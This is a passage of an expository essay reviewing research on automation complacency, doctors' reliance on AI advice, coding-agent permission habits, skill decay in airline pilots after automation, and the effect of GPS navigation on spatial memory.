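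*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to do this for a similar simulation. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and identified the way with the lowest penalty. Applied to earlier data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty than necessary. But their monitoring grew more efficient over time, the opposite of what one would expect if trust were making them careless. In this model, the best strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the doctor's case it depended heavily on the error rate. Whether someone's monitoring counts as "complacent" or "sensible" therefore depends a good deal on the penalties the modeller assumes.

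Moray and Inagaki were right to be strict about the word "complacency", and their point also matters in practice. An employer who thinks staff are being lazy will tell them to concentrate. But if the staff are dividing their time well among too many tasks, the employer has to remove some tasks or accept the missed errors.

The evidence suggests that telling people to concentrate is unlikely to work. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects both groups, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. They thought attention played a central part in both complacency and automation bias. Because automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, adding a second reviewer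 won't necessarily help, particularly if each reviewer expects the other to check.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The more of a task people automate, the better the results while the automation works and the worse the results when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this general pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" means degree of automation. Some of them had already tested it in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

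The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which would be +1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task themselves. Both correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, in experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. This suggests that an AI that points out a suspicious shadow on an X-ray is safer when it fails than one that recommends a treatment. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, and most participants in the meta-analysis were students using laboratory simulations.

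Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model's prediction that more automation makes people worse at handling failures. They studied expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and found no such effect. On one measure, more automation improved the operators' awareness of the situation. They concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

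Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested the lumberjack effect, because the automation never failed. It guided operators through test procedures and kept working while a valve in the plant stuck, and good guidance might well help people deal with a stuck valve. A test of the effect would have required the guidance itself to disappear or give wrong instructions. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the operators' ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch under higher automation. This is a strong reply to the claim that the effect is absent from real workplaces, but it doesn't establish that the effect is present, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

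### Doctors and wrong advice

Experiments in medicine are closer to the case of the radiology department that delegated its X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

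| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The comparison overstates the harm somewhat, because a correct suggestion may have helped people who would have struggled alone. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would also soon lose its users' trust.

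Some of this failure to check may be unrelated to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate regardless of the label. A radiologist might defer to a confident colleague in the same way, although one AI system can advise far more hospitals than one colleague can.

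Doctors who use language models can become more accurate overall and still accept bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers with and without a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. Physicians adopted the model's answer in 64% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, but they also gave up the correct answer in 35% of cases where they were right and it was wrong.

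Citations made the advice more persuasive but didn't help physicians tell good advice from bad. In these disagreements, physicians adopted 34% of the model's correct answers that had no citation and 77% of those that had one. For wrong answers, the share rose even more, from 8% to 65%. The model may have provided citations more often for some kinds of question than others, which could account for part of the difference. Still, citations are supposed to make checking easier, and many of these physicians seem to have relied on the presence of a citation instead of checking the answer.

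In a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the advice did not remove the effect. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In the formula, this difficulty raises c and lowers d.

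The harm can still be small if the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 93 of these, the pathologist using it reached the same wrong diagnosis, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist was also wrong without AI. The AI turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one only 12 times, or about once in 440 readings, and overall accuracy improved with its use.

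These pathologists may have been no better at resisting bad advice than the physicians were. They matched the AI's wrong diagnosis in all but 27 of the 120 readings, so they were right on their own in at most 39 (those 27 plus the 12 they changed). They therefore abandoned a correct diagnosis in at least 31% of such cases, close to the physicians' 35%. The AI's low error rate limited the damage. A hospital that relies on that low rate will be at serious risk if it jumps, as it did when the imaginary radiology department bought a new scanner.

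Most of the randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. A doctor in a clinic has less time per decision than a volunteer with a written case, but the patient may object that the diagnosis makes no sense. It isn't obvious which difference has more effect on whether the doctor checks the model's answer.

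### Letting coding agents act without asking

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default it may ask permission before each action, but a programmer who gets tired of approving them can often tell it to stop asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's own agent, let it act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among users who had completed about 750 sessions.

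Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they still seem to be paying attention. Many now watch the work and step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. This makes sense if most steps are harmless, because people who have to approve every trivial command soon start clicking without reading.

But Bainbridge thought people were bad at watching and stepping in, and interruptions show only the problems that users noticed. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it different work. To find out whether they check too little, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions went unnoticed and how much effort it would have taken to catch them.

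### Ways to keep people checking

One remedy is to hand the task back to people from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants were poor at noticing automation failures for the first 40 minutes. Some then took over engine monitoring for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than people whose automation had never been interrupted. Handing the task back worked about equally well whether it was done for everyone or only for those who were monitoring badly.

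The experiment followed people for only 40 minutes after the manual period, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether radiologists should read scans unaided for an hour a day or a day a month. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with practice on a simulator where that was impossible. For an office worker, this could mean writing every tenth report without AI. The employer would get slower work and, if the AI is better, worse reports.

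Managers could also plant errors. If an AI makes one real error in 1,000 outputs and a manager secretly adds ten fake ones, a reviewer has eleven errors to find and a much better reason to look. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. They might then do all the work themselves and check the computer as well. In one study Bainbridge cited, this made the whole system perform worse than it did without the computer.

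Showing people failures during training partly prevents this problem. In a laboratory experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had met rare failures of a decision aid in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though this might not be enough to stop them from following wrong advice. The experiment is a small exception to the discouraging findings on training, and it suggests that letting people see a system fail works better than telling them it can.

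Planted errors also make sense only where people check too little. For the doctor whose checks had become worth 50p each, planted errors would waste £2 of time per note. The 500 medical practices are a much better case, because each has too little reason of its own to look for the shared fault. Their supplier or a regulator could plant errors in a small sample of letters and pay for the extra checking, as long as someone removed them before they reached a patient's file.

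A third approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they can't simply accept its suggestion and they keep practising. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors diagnosed cases with AI giving either the first opinion or the second. Doctors were more accurate under both arrangements than with conventional resources. This is some evidence that hospitals can ask doctors to go first without losing the benefit of AI, but overall accuracy doesn't measure how often doctors accepted bad advice.

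Forming one's own answer first is only partial protection. Physicians gave up 35% of the answers they had got right on their own in favor of a language model's. Answering first also takes time on every case, including the great majority where the AI is right, so a busy department has more reason to drop this remedy than any other. A department could reduce the time spent by requiring an independent answer on a random tenth of cases. The disagreements would give it an estimate of how often the AI is wrong, which people who have stopped checking no longer have.

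## How unused skills fade, and what happened to airline pilots

People who only glance at a system's answers stop practising the task, and skills fade without practice. How fast they fade depends heavily on the skill, and researchers' estimates of the typical rate differ.

### How much people forget

The best-known summary of this research is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, who pooled 189 data points from 53 studies. Their main result, as Krakauer (2026) reports in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, was that skill loss was close to zero immediately after training and grew to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice.

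A standard deviation measures how widely a group's scores vary. Suppose newly trained people average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A decline of 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice would lower their average to 56. If the original scores followed a bell curve, only about 8% of the group scored that low right after training. But standard deviations don't measure how much harm the loss does. If everyone is nearly perfect after training, their scores hardly vary, and even a trivial decline can amount to 1.4 standard deviations.

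Newer evidence points to a slower decline. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which pools 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06, or roughly 1 and 0.7 over a year. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training in about 6.5 months, and half of the speed in about 13. For workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* reports an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time since practice.

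The 2025 analysis covers only skills that involve movement, so it doesn't show how fast someone forgets how to interpret an X-ray. Arthur and colleagues compared mental and physical tasks and found that skill at the mental ones decayed faster. A likely reason is that physical tasks often provide their own cues. A cyclist who leans too far feels it at once, but a nurse who forgets the fourth step of a procedure may get no hint that anything is missing. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

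Relearning is usually faster than learning for the first time, because a memory too weak to use can still speed up practice. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in the 1880s by relearning lists of nonsense syllables that he could no longer recite. If a list took 20 minutes to learn and 12 to relearn, he had saved 40% of the work. This helps with fallback skills only when there is time to practice. A radiology department with three months' notice that its software is going away can relearn, but a pilot whose autopilot fails has to rely on whatever skill is left. Tatel points out that study participants who get several attempts at a test also relearn while taking it, so their average score understates how much they had lost.

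A short refresher doesn't always fully restore a skill. Tatel cites research on tank crews, whose ability to operate the gunner's position or a missile launcher declined without practice and often did not recover fully after simple refresher exercises.

### Recent practice and long experience

Airline pilots have delegated much of their work to machines for decades, and researchers can test the pilots in simulators that reproduce failures realistically. On a modern airliner, the autopilot steers and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A pilot who steers by hand can still follow the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer.

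*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes tests of 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. (A journal article followed in 2010.) With one working engine and none of the three aids, the pilots followed radio beams down towards a runway through cloud and a crosswind. When they still couldn't see the runway at the minimum height, they had to climb away. Examiners rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weak, although none had failed the licence check just before.

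The number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the previous month predicted how well they flew, but their total flying hours, which ranged from 500 to 17,900, did not. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches held their airspeed more steadily. After adjustment for total hours, the correlation between recent practice and variation in speed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the remaining differences in steadiness. Ebbatson examined 74 measures of each flight and found that 12 were significantly related to recent practice, while chance alone would produce about four.

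Pilots have some choice about how often they fly by hand, so the best ones may practise more because they are good at it. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) reduces this problem by comparing short-haul and long-haul crews, whose schedules largely determine how many landings they make. An airline's rostering department picked 126 pilots at random, and Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give their backgrounds:

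| Group | Pilots | Average total flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

In a simulator, each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, after the autopilot and flight director had failed. The short-haul pilots stayed closer to the ideal path, even though the long-haul pilots of the same rank had thousands more flying hours. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or time since flight school did.

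A different weakness of this comparison is that the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the much larger A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the aircraft could still account for some of the gap. Habit may also explain some of it. In the vertical direction, 78% of short-haul flight segments showed constant small corrections, compared with 57% of long-haul ones, but a pilot who leaves a small, steady error alone saves effort and may still be able to correct it. Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same type of simulator, so aircraft type can't explain that result. Together, the two studies make a good case that recent practice matters, although neither followed the same pilots as their practice declined.

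Pilots may not notice a decline in their own flying. A 2010 article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes 30 American airline pilots who rated their instrument flying highly but flew five basic manoeuvres below the certification standard without a briefing beforehand. By contrast, 77% of Ebbatson's sample thought automation had weakened their skills.

### Which flying skills lasted

A pilot flying by hand has to steer the aircraft, know where it is, remember what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, took the distinction between steering and these mental skills from a 1971 experiment that trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills had barely suffered, but they had become much worse at recalling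 procedures, doing mental calculations and keeping track of their position.

Casner and colleagues tested whether automation had the same effect on professional pilots. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours. Only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Yet when the pilots flew this way during the arrival phase, they left the assigned course on just one of 48 occasions. They missed more speed and height targets than with the autopilot on, but the differences were too small to establish with a sample of 16.

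They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons on the ground, or to diagnose faulty instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 |
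| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 |
| Hold the assigned height with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 |

The pilots still knew how to work the beacon equipment. Most of their serious errors came from failing to look at the chart, work out where they were and prepare for the next step, tasks the flight computer normally does for them. When instruments were faulty, the pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but about a third never checked the other altimeters or heading indicators, which were working.

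These results probably reflect skill loss more than failure to learn, since all 16 pilots reported considerable early training with beacons and 13 reported the same for puzzling instrument readings. But Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the pilots once performed these tasks and no comparison group of pilots from older cockpits. They also told the co-pilot not to point out mistakes, though a real colleague would.

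The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills by following along while the computer does the work, and lose them by daydreaming. That would make complacency a cause of skill loss as well as of missed errors. However, pilots who daydream may navigate badly on the day regardless of what they did on earlier flights.

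An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to work with or without automation. Volz and Dorneich did this in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (2020), and Volz (2018) gives the figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Fifty-nine students learned to calculate headings, flight times and fuel with a kind of circular slide rule, and came back every two weeks for five sessions. One group always used the slide rule, one used a tablet in the three middle sessions, and one alternated. Only 46 students finished.

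The tablet group's accuracy fell from 78% to 37%, a significantly larger drop than the slide-rule group's, from 73% to 50%. (Volz also gives the tablet group's first score as 95% in one place, but 78% fits the group's reported average decline.) But the three groups' final scores did not differ significantly, so the experiment is only modest evidence that using the tablet left people worse off. The tablet group also rated the last session about twice as demanding as the slide-rule group did.

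Surprisingly, the students who kept practising also got worse, mostly within the first two weeks. Volz suspects this was because nobody told them whether their answers were right. If so, reading a tenth of scans without AI will do a radiologist little good unless they find out which readings were correct.

Skill at supervising automation can fade as well. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for six to twelve months and eight who had been away for one to two years. Knowledge of how the autopilot, autothrottle and flight computer work together seemed to fade most. The result is tentative because the groups were small and time away did not explain all the differences. It suggests that a person who returns to work after a long break may be rusty both at the task and at catching the machine's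 mistakes.

### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Writers on automation often use two crashes as examples of lost flying skill. In June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A co-pilot pulled the nose up and mostly kept it up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

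In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, listed the co-pilot's control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes. It attributed these partly to the absence of any training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there, which is closer to never having learned a skill than to losing it.

The automation also confused the crew. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At times the flight director also displayed commands to raise the nose. In Casner and colleagues' test with false airspeed readings, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, so we shouldn't treat the Air France crew's response as typical of pilots who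 rely on automation.

In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather. The radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service, so the crew had to judge it by eye. The captain at the controls, who was still training on the 777, selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. As a result, the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed, and the crew didn't realise. The aircraft slowed, sank and hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

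In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. Contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as well as poor training in visual approaches and fatigue. The board also thought Asiana's pilots would benefit from more flying by hand, and that with that practice the captain might have noticed the falling speed and added power.

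Haslbeck and colleagues cite both crashes as cases of inadequate manual skill due to a lack of recent practice and training. The investigators' findings point much more strongly to a lack of training than to a lack of recent practice. Skill loss may have contributed to the Asiana crash, but investigators did not name it as the main cause of either crash.

### Why fewer accidents don't settle the question

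Flying became far safer while automation spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an airline accident or attack fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, credits automation with a substantial part of the improvement. Better engines, weather forecasts and collision warnings also helped. This record is evidence against the claim that automation has made pilots dangerous.

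Average safety can improve while pilots get worse at handling rare failures. Suppose routine errors once caused 4 accidents per million flights. On another 100 flights per million, equipment failed and the pilots had to cope alone, and they crashed in one such case in 1,000. These cases added 0.1 accidents, for a total of 4.1 per million. Automation then cuts routine accidents to 0.3 per million, but the pilots get out of practice and crash in three cases in 1,000, which adds another 0.3. The total is now 0.6, so flying is nearly seven times safer, although pilots are three times as likely to crash when they have to take over. Automation would make flying more dangerous overall only if pilots became more than 38 times as likely to crash in these cases.

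A rising share of accidents due to poor hand flying is weak evidence of skill loss, because the share also rises when other accidents become rarer. In the same example, failed takeovers go from about 2% of accidents to half of them, but their share would have risen to 25% even if the pilots had kept all their skill.

To find out which of these happened, researchers would need to know how often crews in each decade had to take over and how often they coped. Accident statistics leave out most of the crews that coped. The simulator studies include good and bad performances, but they compare pilots with one another, not with the pilots of 1975. So the safety record is strong evidence that automating airliners was worthwhile, but it is little help in judging whether fallback skill declined.

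### What regulators ask airlines to do

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety notice encouraging airlines to let their pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. In a January 2016 audit of the FAA's oversight of cockpit automation, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General concluded that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, or whether their training gave them enough practice at it. The FAA issued another safety notice in 2017, on keeping pilots proficient. Its main guidance now is a November 2022 advisory circular on managing an aircraft's flight path, which is non-binding, like the notices.

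Some practice is compulsory. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through a departure and an arrival. This covers much of what the Air France crew had never learned. To stay current, an American airline pilot must also make three take-offs and landings every 90 days. But these rules set no minimum amount of hand flying on ordinary flights, so a pilot can meet the landing requirement with the autopilot on for most of every approach.

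EASA updated its advice in June 2025. It encourages airlines to include hand flying in training and, where feasible, on passenger flights, but it considers the problem too minor to justify a binding safety directive. It is more cautious than the FAA about practice with passengers on board, and wants airlines to consider weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience first.

A regulator might be cautious about hand-flying practice because the pilots who most need it are the most likely to have an accident while getting it. Ebbatson describes an example. The pilots of an Airbus A321 chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport in England by hand because the weather was fairly good. They had set up the flight director incorrectly, drifted slightly too high and switched the flight director off. The pilot flying then let the speed drop too far, and the tail struck the runway and was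 substantially damaged. Investigators considered poor manual skill a significant factor.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training heads and chief pilots at about 23 airlines. Some respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because airlines record every flight automatically, and pilots don't want to be recorded straying outside the normal limits. Others said that less experienced pilots practise least. Many airlines discourage or forbid hand flying on passenger flights. EASA wants airlines to use the same flight data to monitor the effects of manual practice, which is sensible, but pilots will keep avoiding practice if they expect to get into trouble for small deviations.

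The survey is too small, and relies too much on managers' opinions, to measure how well pilots fly or to justify the word "crisis". Three in ten respondents said they knew little about their own pilots' manual proficiency. All the European airlines in the survey said their pilots practised flying by hand both in simulators and on ordinary flights, yet EASA reports that some European operators require full automation at all times except take-off and landing.

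### Why pilots may be a best case

Most workers who delegate tasks to AI have much less protection against skill loss than pilots do. Pilots must show they can fly to get a licence, are tested regularly afterwards, and can practise engine failures safely in a simulator. They usually handle take-offs and landings themselves, even at airlines that insist on automation. An accountant whose firm adopts AI may never again have to prepare accounts alone, and no examiner will check whether they still can.

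The pilots' hand-eye skills lasted best, but office workers use these skills least. AI tools mostly take over mental work, such as remembering steps, checking whether a figure is plausible and working out what to do next. This work resembles the navigation and diagnosis that gave the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues so much trouble. The researchers also warned that hand-eye skills might not last so well if airlines reduced early training in them. A trainee accountant who used AI from the start would have no early training in doing the work without it.

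In another respect, aviation is an unusually hard case, because a pilot may have only seconds to take over. An accountant whose software fails can often ask a colleague, look up the rules or extend the deadline. Relearning a skill is faster than learning it the first time, which helps someone who has a few weeks. A loss of skill that would be deadly in a cockpit may therefore only cost money in an office.

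Simulators have limits too. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers thought the training might cover only a few familiar failures. A radiology department could easily build a cheap simulator with hundreds of different cases from old X-rays with known diagnoses, but it would have to give its radiologists time to use it when they could be clearing the day's scans with AI.

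## Navigation apps and spatial skill

Navigation is a useful example of a skill that people delegate by choice and have no duty to practise. Airline pilots must regularly prove that they can fly, but nobody checks whether motorists can still find their way without GPS.

Someone travelling unaided has to work out where they are, choose a route and decide where to turn. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load* that navigation apps now do all of this. Unaided travellers also build a mental map, a rough knowledge of where streets and landmarks are in relation to one another. Apps don't build this map for their users, but users can now reach their destination without one.

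Psychologists distinguish two ways of remembering a route. With *spatial memory*, a driver learns that the station is north of the church, and can work out a detour if the road is closed. With *stimulus-response* learning, the driver remembers to turn left at the church, which takes little thought but doesn't help if they approach from another direction. Following an app's spoken instructions is much more like stimulus-response learning.

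People who rely on a navigation app could fail to learn a particular place, or they could lose some of their general ability to navigate. Suppose a nurse moves to Leeds, follows an app for a year and still doesn't know which way the hospital is from home. The nurse has failed to learn Leeds, and a few weeks of exploring would probably fix that. If the nurse then moves to Bristol, gives up the app and learns the city more slowly than they once would have, they have lost some of their general ability. There is better evidence for the first loss than for the second.

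### Learning a new place with an app

In an experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues (2008), people walked six routes using GPS, a paper map or their memory of one guided walk. At the end of each route, they pointed towards the start and sketched the route. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the guided-walk group, and walked further and stopped more often than either of the other groups. The Psychologist reports that the researchers partly blamed unfamiliar technology and small screens, which are probably less of a problem today.

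Later experiments gave mixed results. Münzer and colleagues (2012) found that people following GPS-style directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass, but learned the layout less well. Ishikawa and Takahashi (2014), in *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, found that users of a tool that displayed the route remembered scenes less well than users of a paper map that didn't show it. But when Ishikawa compared GPS with paper maps again in 2019, people estimated directions equally well after using either.

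Ben-Elia (2021), in *An exploratory real-world wayfinding experiment*, randomly assigned drivers to navigate an unfamiliar neighbourhood in their own cars with either spoken Google Maps directions or a paper map. Random assignment prevented poor navigators from ending up mostly in the GPS group. The drivers with spoken directions learned less about the neighbourhood, and their memory for landmarks suffered more than their memory for the route. Kelly, Lim and Carpenter (2022) found that turn-by-turn directions did not harm route learning. *Motoric Engagement, But Not Decision-making, During Encoding Influences Route Memory* (2024) likewise found that a visual aid in a virtual environment did not harm route memory as long as people controlled their own movement.

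Some comparisons also let map users study the area for longer beforehand. In a driving simulation by Burnett and Lee (2005), described in *Smartphones and Cognition*, one group studied a map for as long as they liked, while the other had 20 seconds with it before following voice directions. If the first group knew the area better afterwards, the extra study may have been the reason.

The most recent meta-analysis is by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, who reviewed 23 studies and pooled results from 18 of them:

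| Outcome | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an area | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The correlation of −0.18 is small. GPS use accounts for about 3% of the differences in what people know about an area. The figure also combines single-session experiments with surveys of long-term habits, so it isn't a clean measure of either kind of loss. In the six experiments that tested knowledge of an area, GPS users did worse in two, better on at least one measure in two, and about the same in the other two.

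Miola and colleagues rated 16 of the 23 studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. Only 7 of the 11 experiments reported assigning people at random, and none randomly assigned people to use GPS for months. The randomised evidence therefore covers what people learn on a particular trip, while all the evidence on general ability comes from weaker designs.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

The best-known study of general ability is Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. They tested 50 adults aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed interviews. They ran all the tests in virtual mazes without GPS.

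In the first maze, 12 paths spread out from a platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw two neighbouring paths at a time and learned which one led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would tend to go wrong, while someone who had learned where the path lay relative to the pyramids would not. Participants did all this twice, so the second round also measured whether they learned from their mistakes in the first.

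The second maze had eight paths. Participants collected objects from four of them, then had to find the rest without revisiting the first four. Afterwards they drew a map and described the landmarks they had noticed and used.

The researchers later invited everyone back, and 13 people returned an average of 3.2 years after the first session. The last column below gives the correlation between hours of GPS use between sessions and change in score, adjusted for first score and earlier GPS use, with the researchers' 95% intervals in brackets.

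| Measure | Lifetime GPS use, 50 drivers | GPS use since first session, 13 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| First maze, round one | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.05 (−0.60 to 0.60) |
| First maze, round two | −0.08 (−0.36 to 0.15) | −0.68 (−0.91 to −0.10) |
| Use of spatial memory in second maze | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) | −0.27 (−0.77 to 0.44) |
| Map drawing | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.52 (−0.79 to −0.21) |
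| Landmarks used | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.05) | −0.32 (−0.68 to −0.05) |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 (−0.42 to −0.09) | −0.57 (−0.95 to 0.61) |

Among the 50 drivers, 5 of the 11 measures were significantly related to lifetime GPS use, all in the direction the researchers expected. But the researchers used one-sided intervals, which make it easier to rule out zero. A standard two-sided interval for the strongest of the five correlations, −0.26, would run from about −0.50 to 0.02, so even that correlation could be due to chance. A study would need almost 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.20 with a two-sided interval.

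The follow-up produced larger correlations, but with 13 people, one or two unusual participants can create a large correlation or hide one. A standard confidence interval for the map-drawing correlation would run from about −0.85 to 0.12. On the first maze, heavier GPS users in the full sample did worse in round one but not clearly worse in round two, while in the follow-up, heavier use was associated with decline in round two but not in round one. The map-drawing results were more consistent. All 13 people had used GPS in the meantime, so the follow-up can't show how they would have changed without it.

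This evidence justifies a larger study but doesn't establish that GPS use erodes spatial memory. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions, although their paper's title states the effect as fact. Krakauer, whose model treats maps and satellite navigation as opposite kinds of tool, rates the evidence on GPS as "strong", which seems too generous.

### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

People who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS, so heavy users might have been poor navigators before they started using it. Miola and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, according to PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*.

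Dahmani and Bohbot asked people to rate their own sense of direction, to check whether poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate. The ratings were almost unrelated to lifetime GPS use (a correlation of 0.07), so the researchers concluded that this was probably not the case. Their argument depends on people knowing how well they navigate. In the same sample, self-ratings were unrelated to performance in the second maze, and people who rated themselves higher did worse in round two of the first maze. Someone could be a weak navigator without realising it, and still prefer GPS because reading a map feels like hard work.

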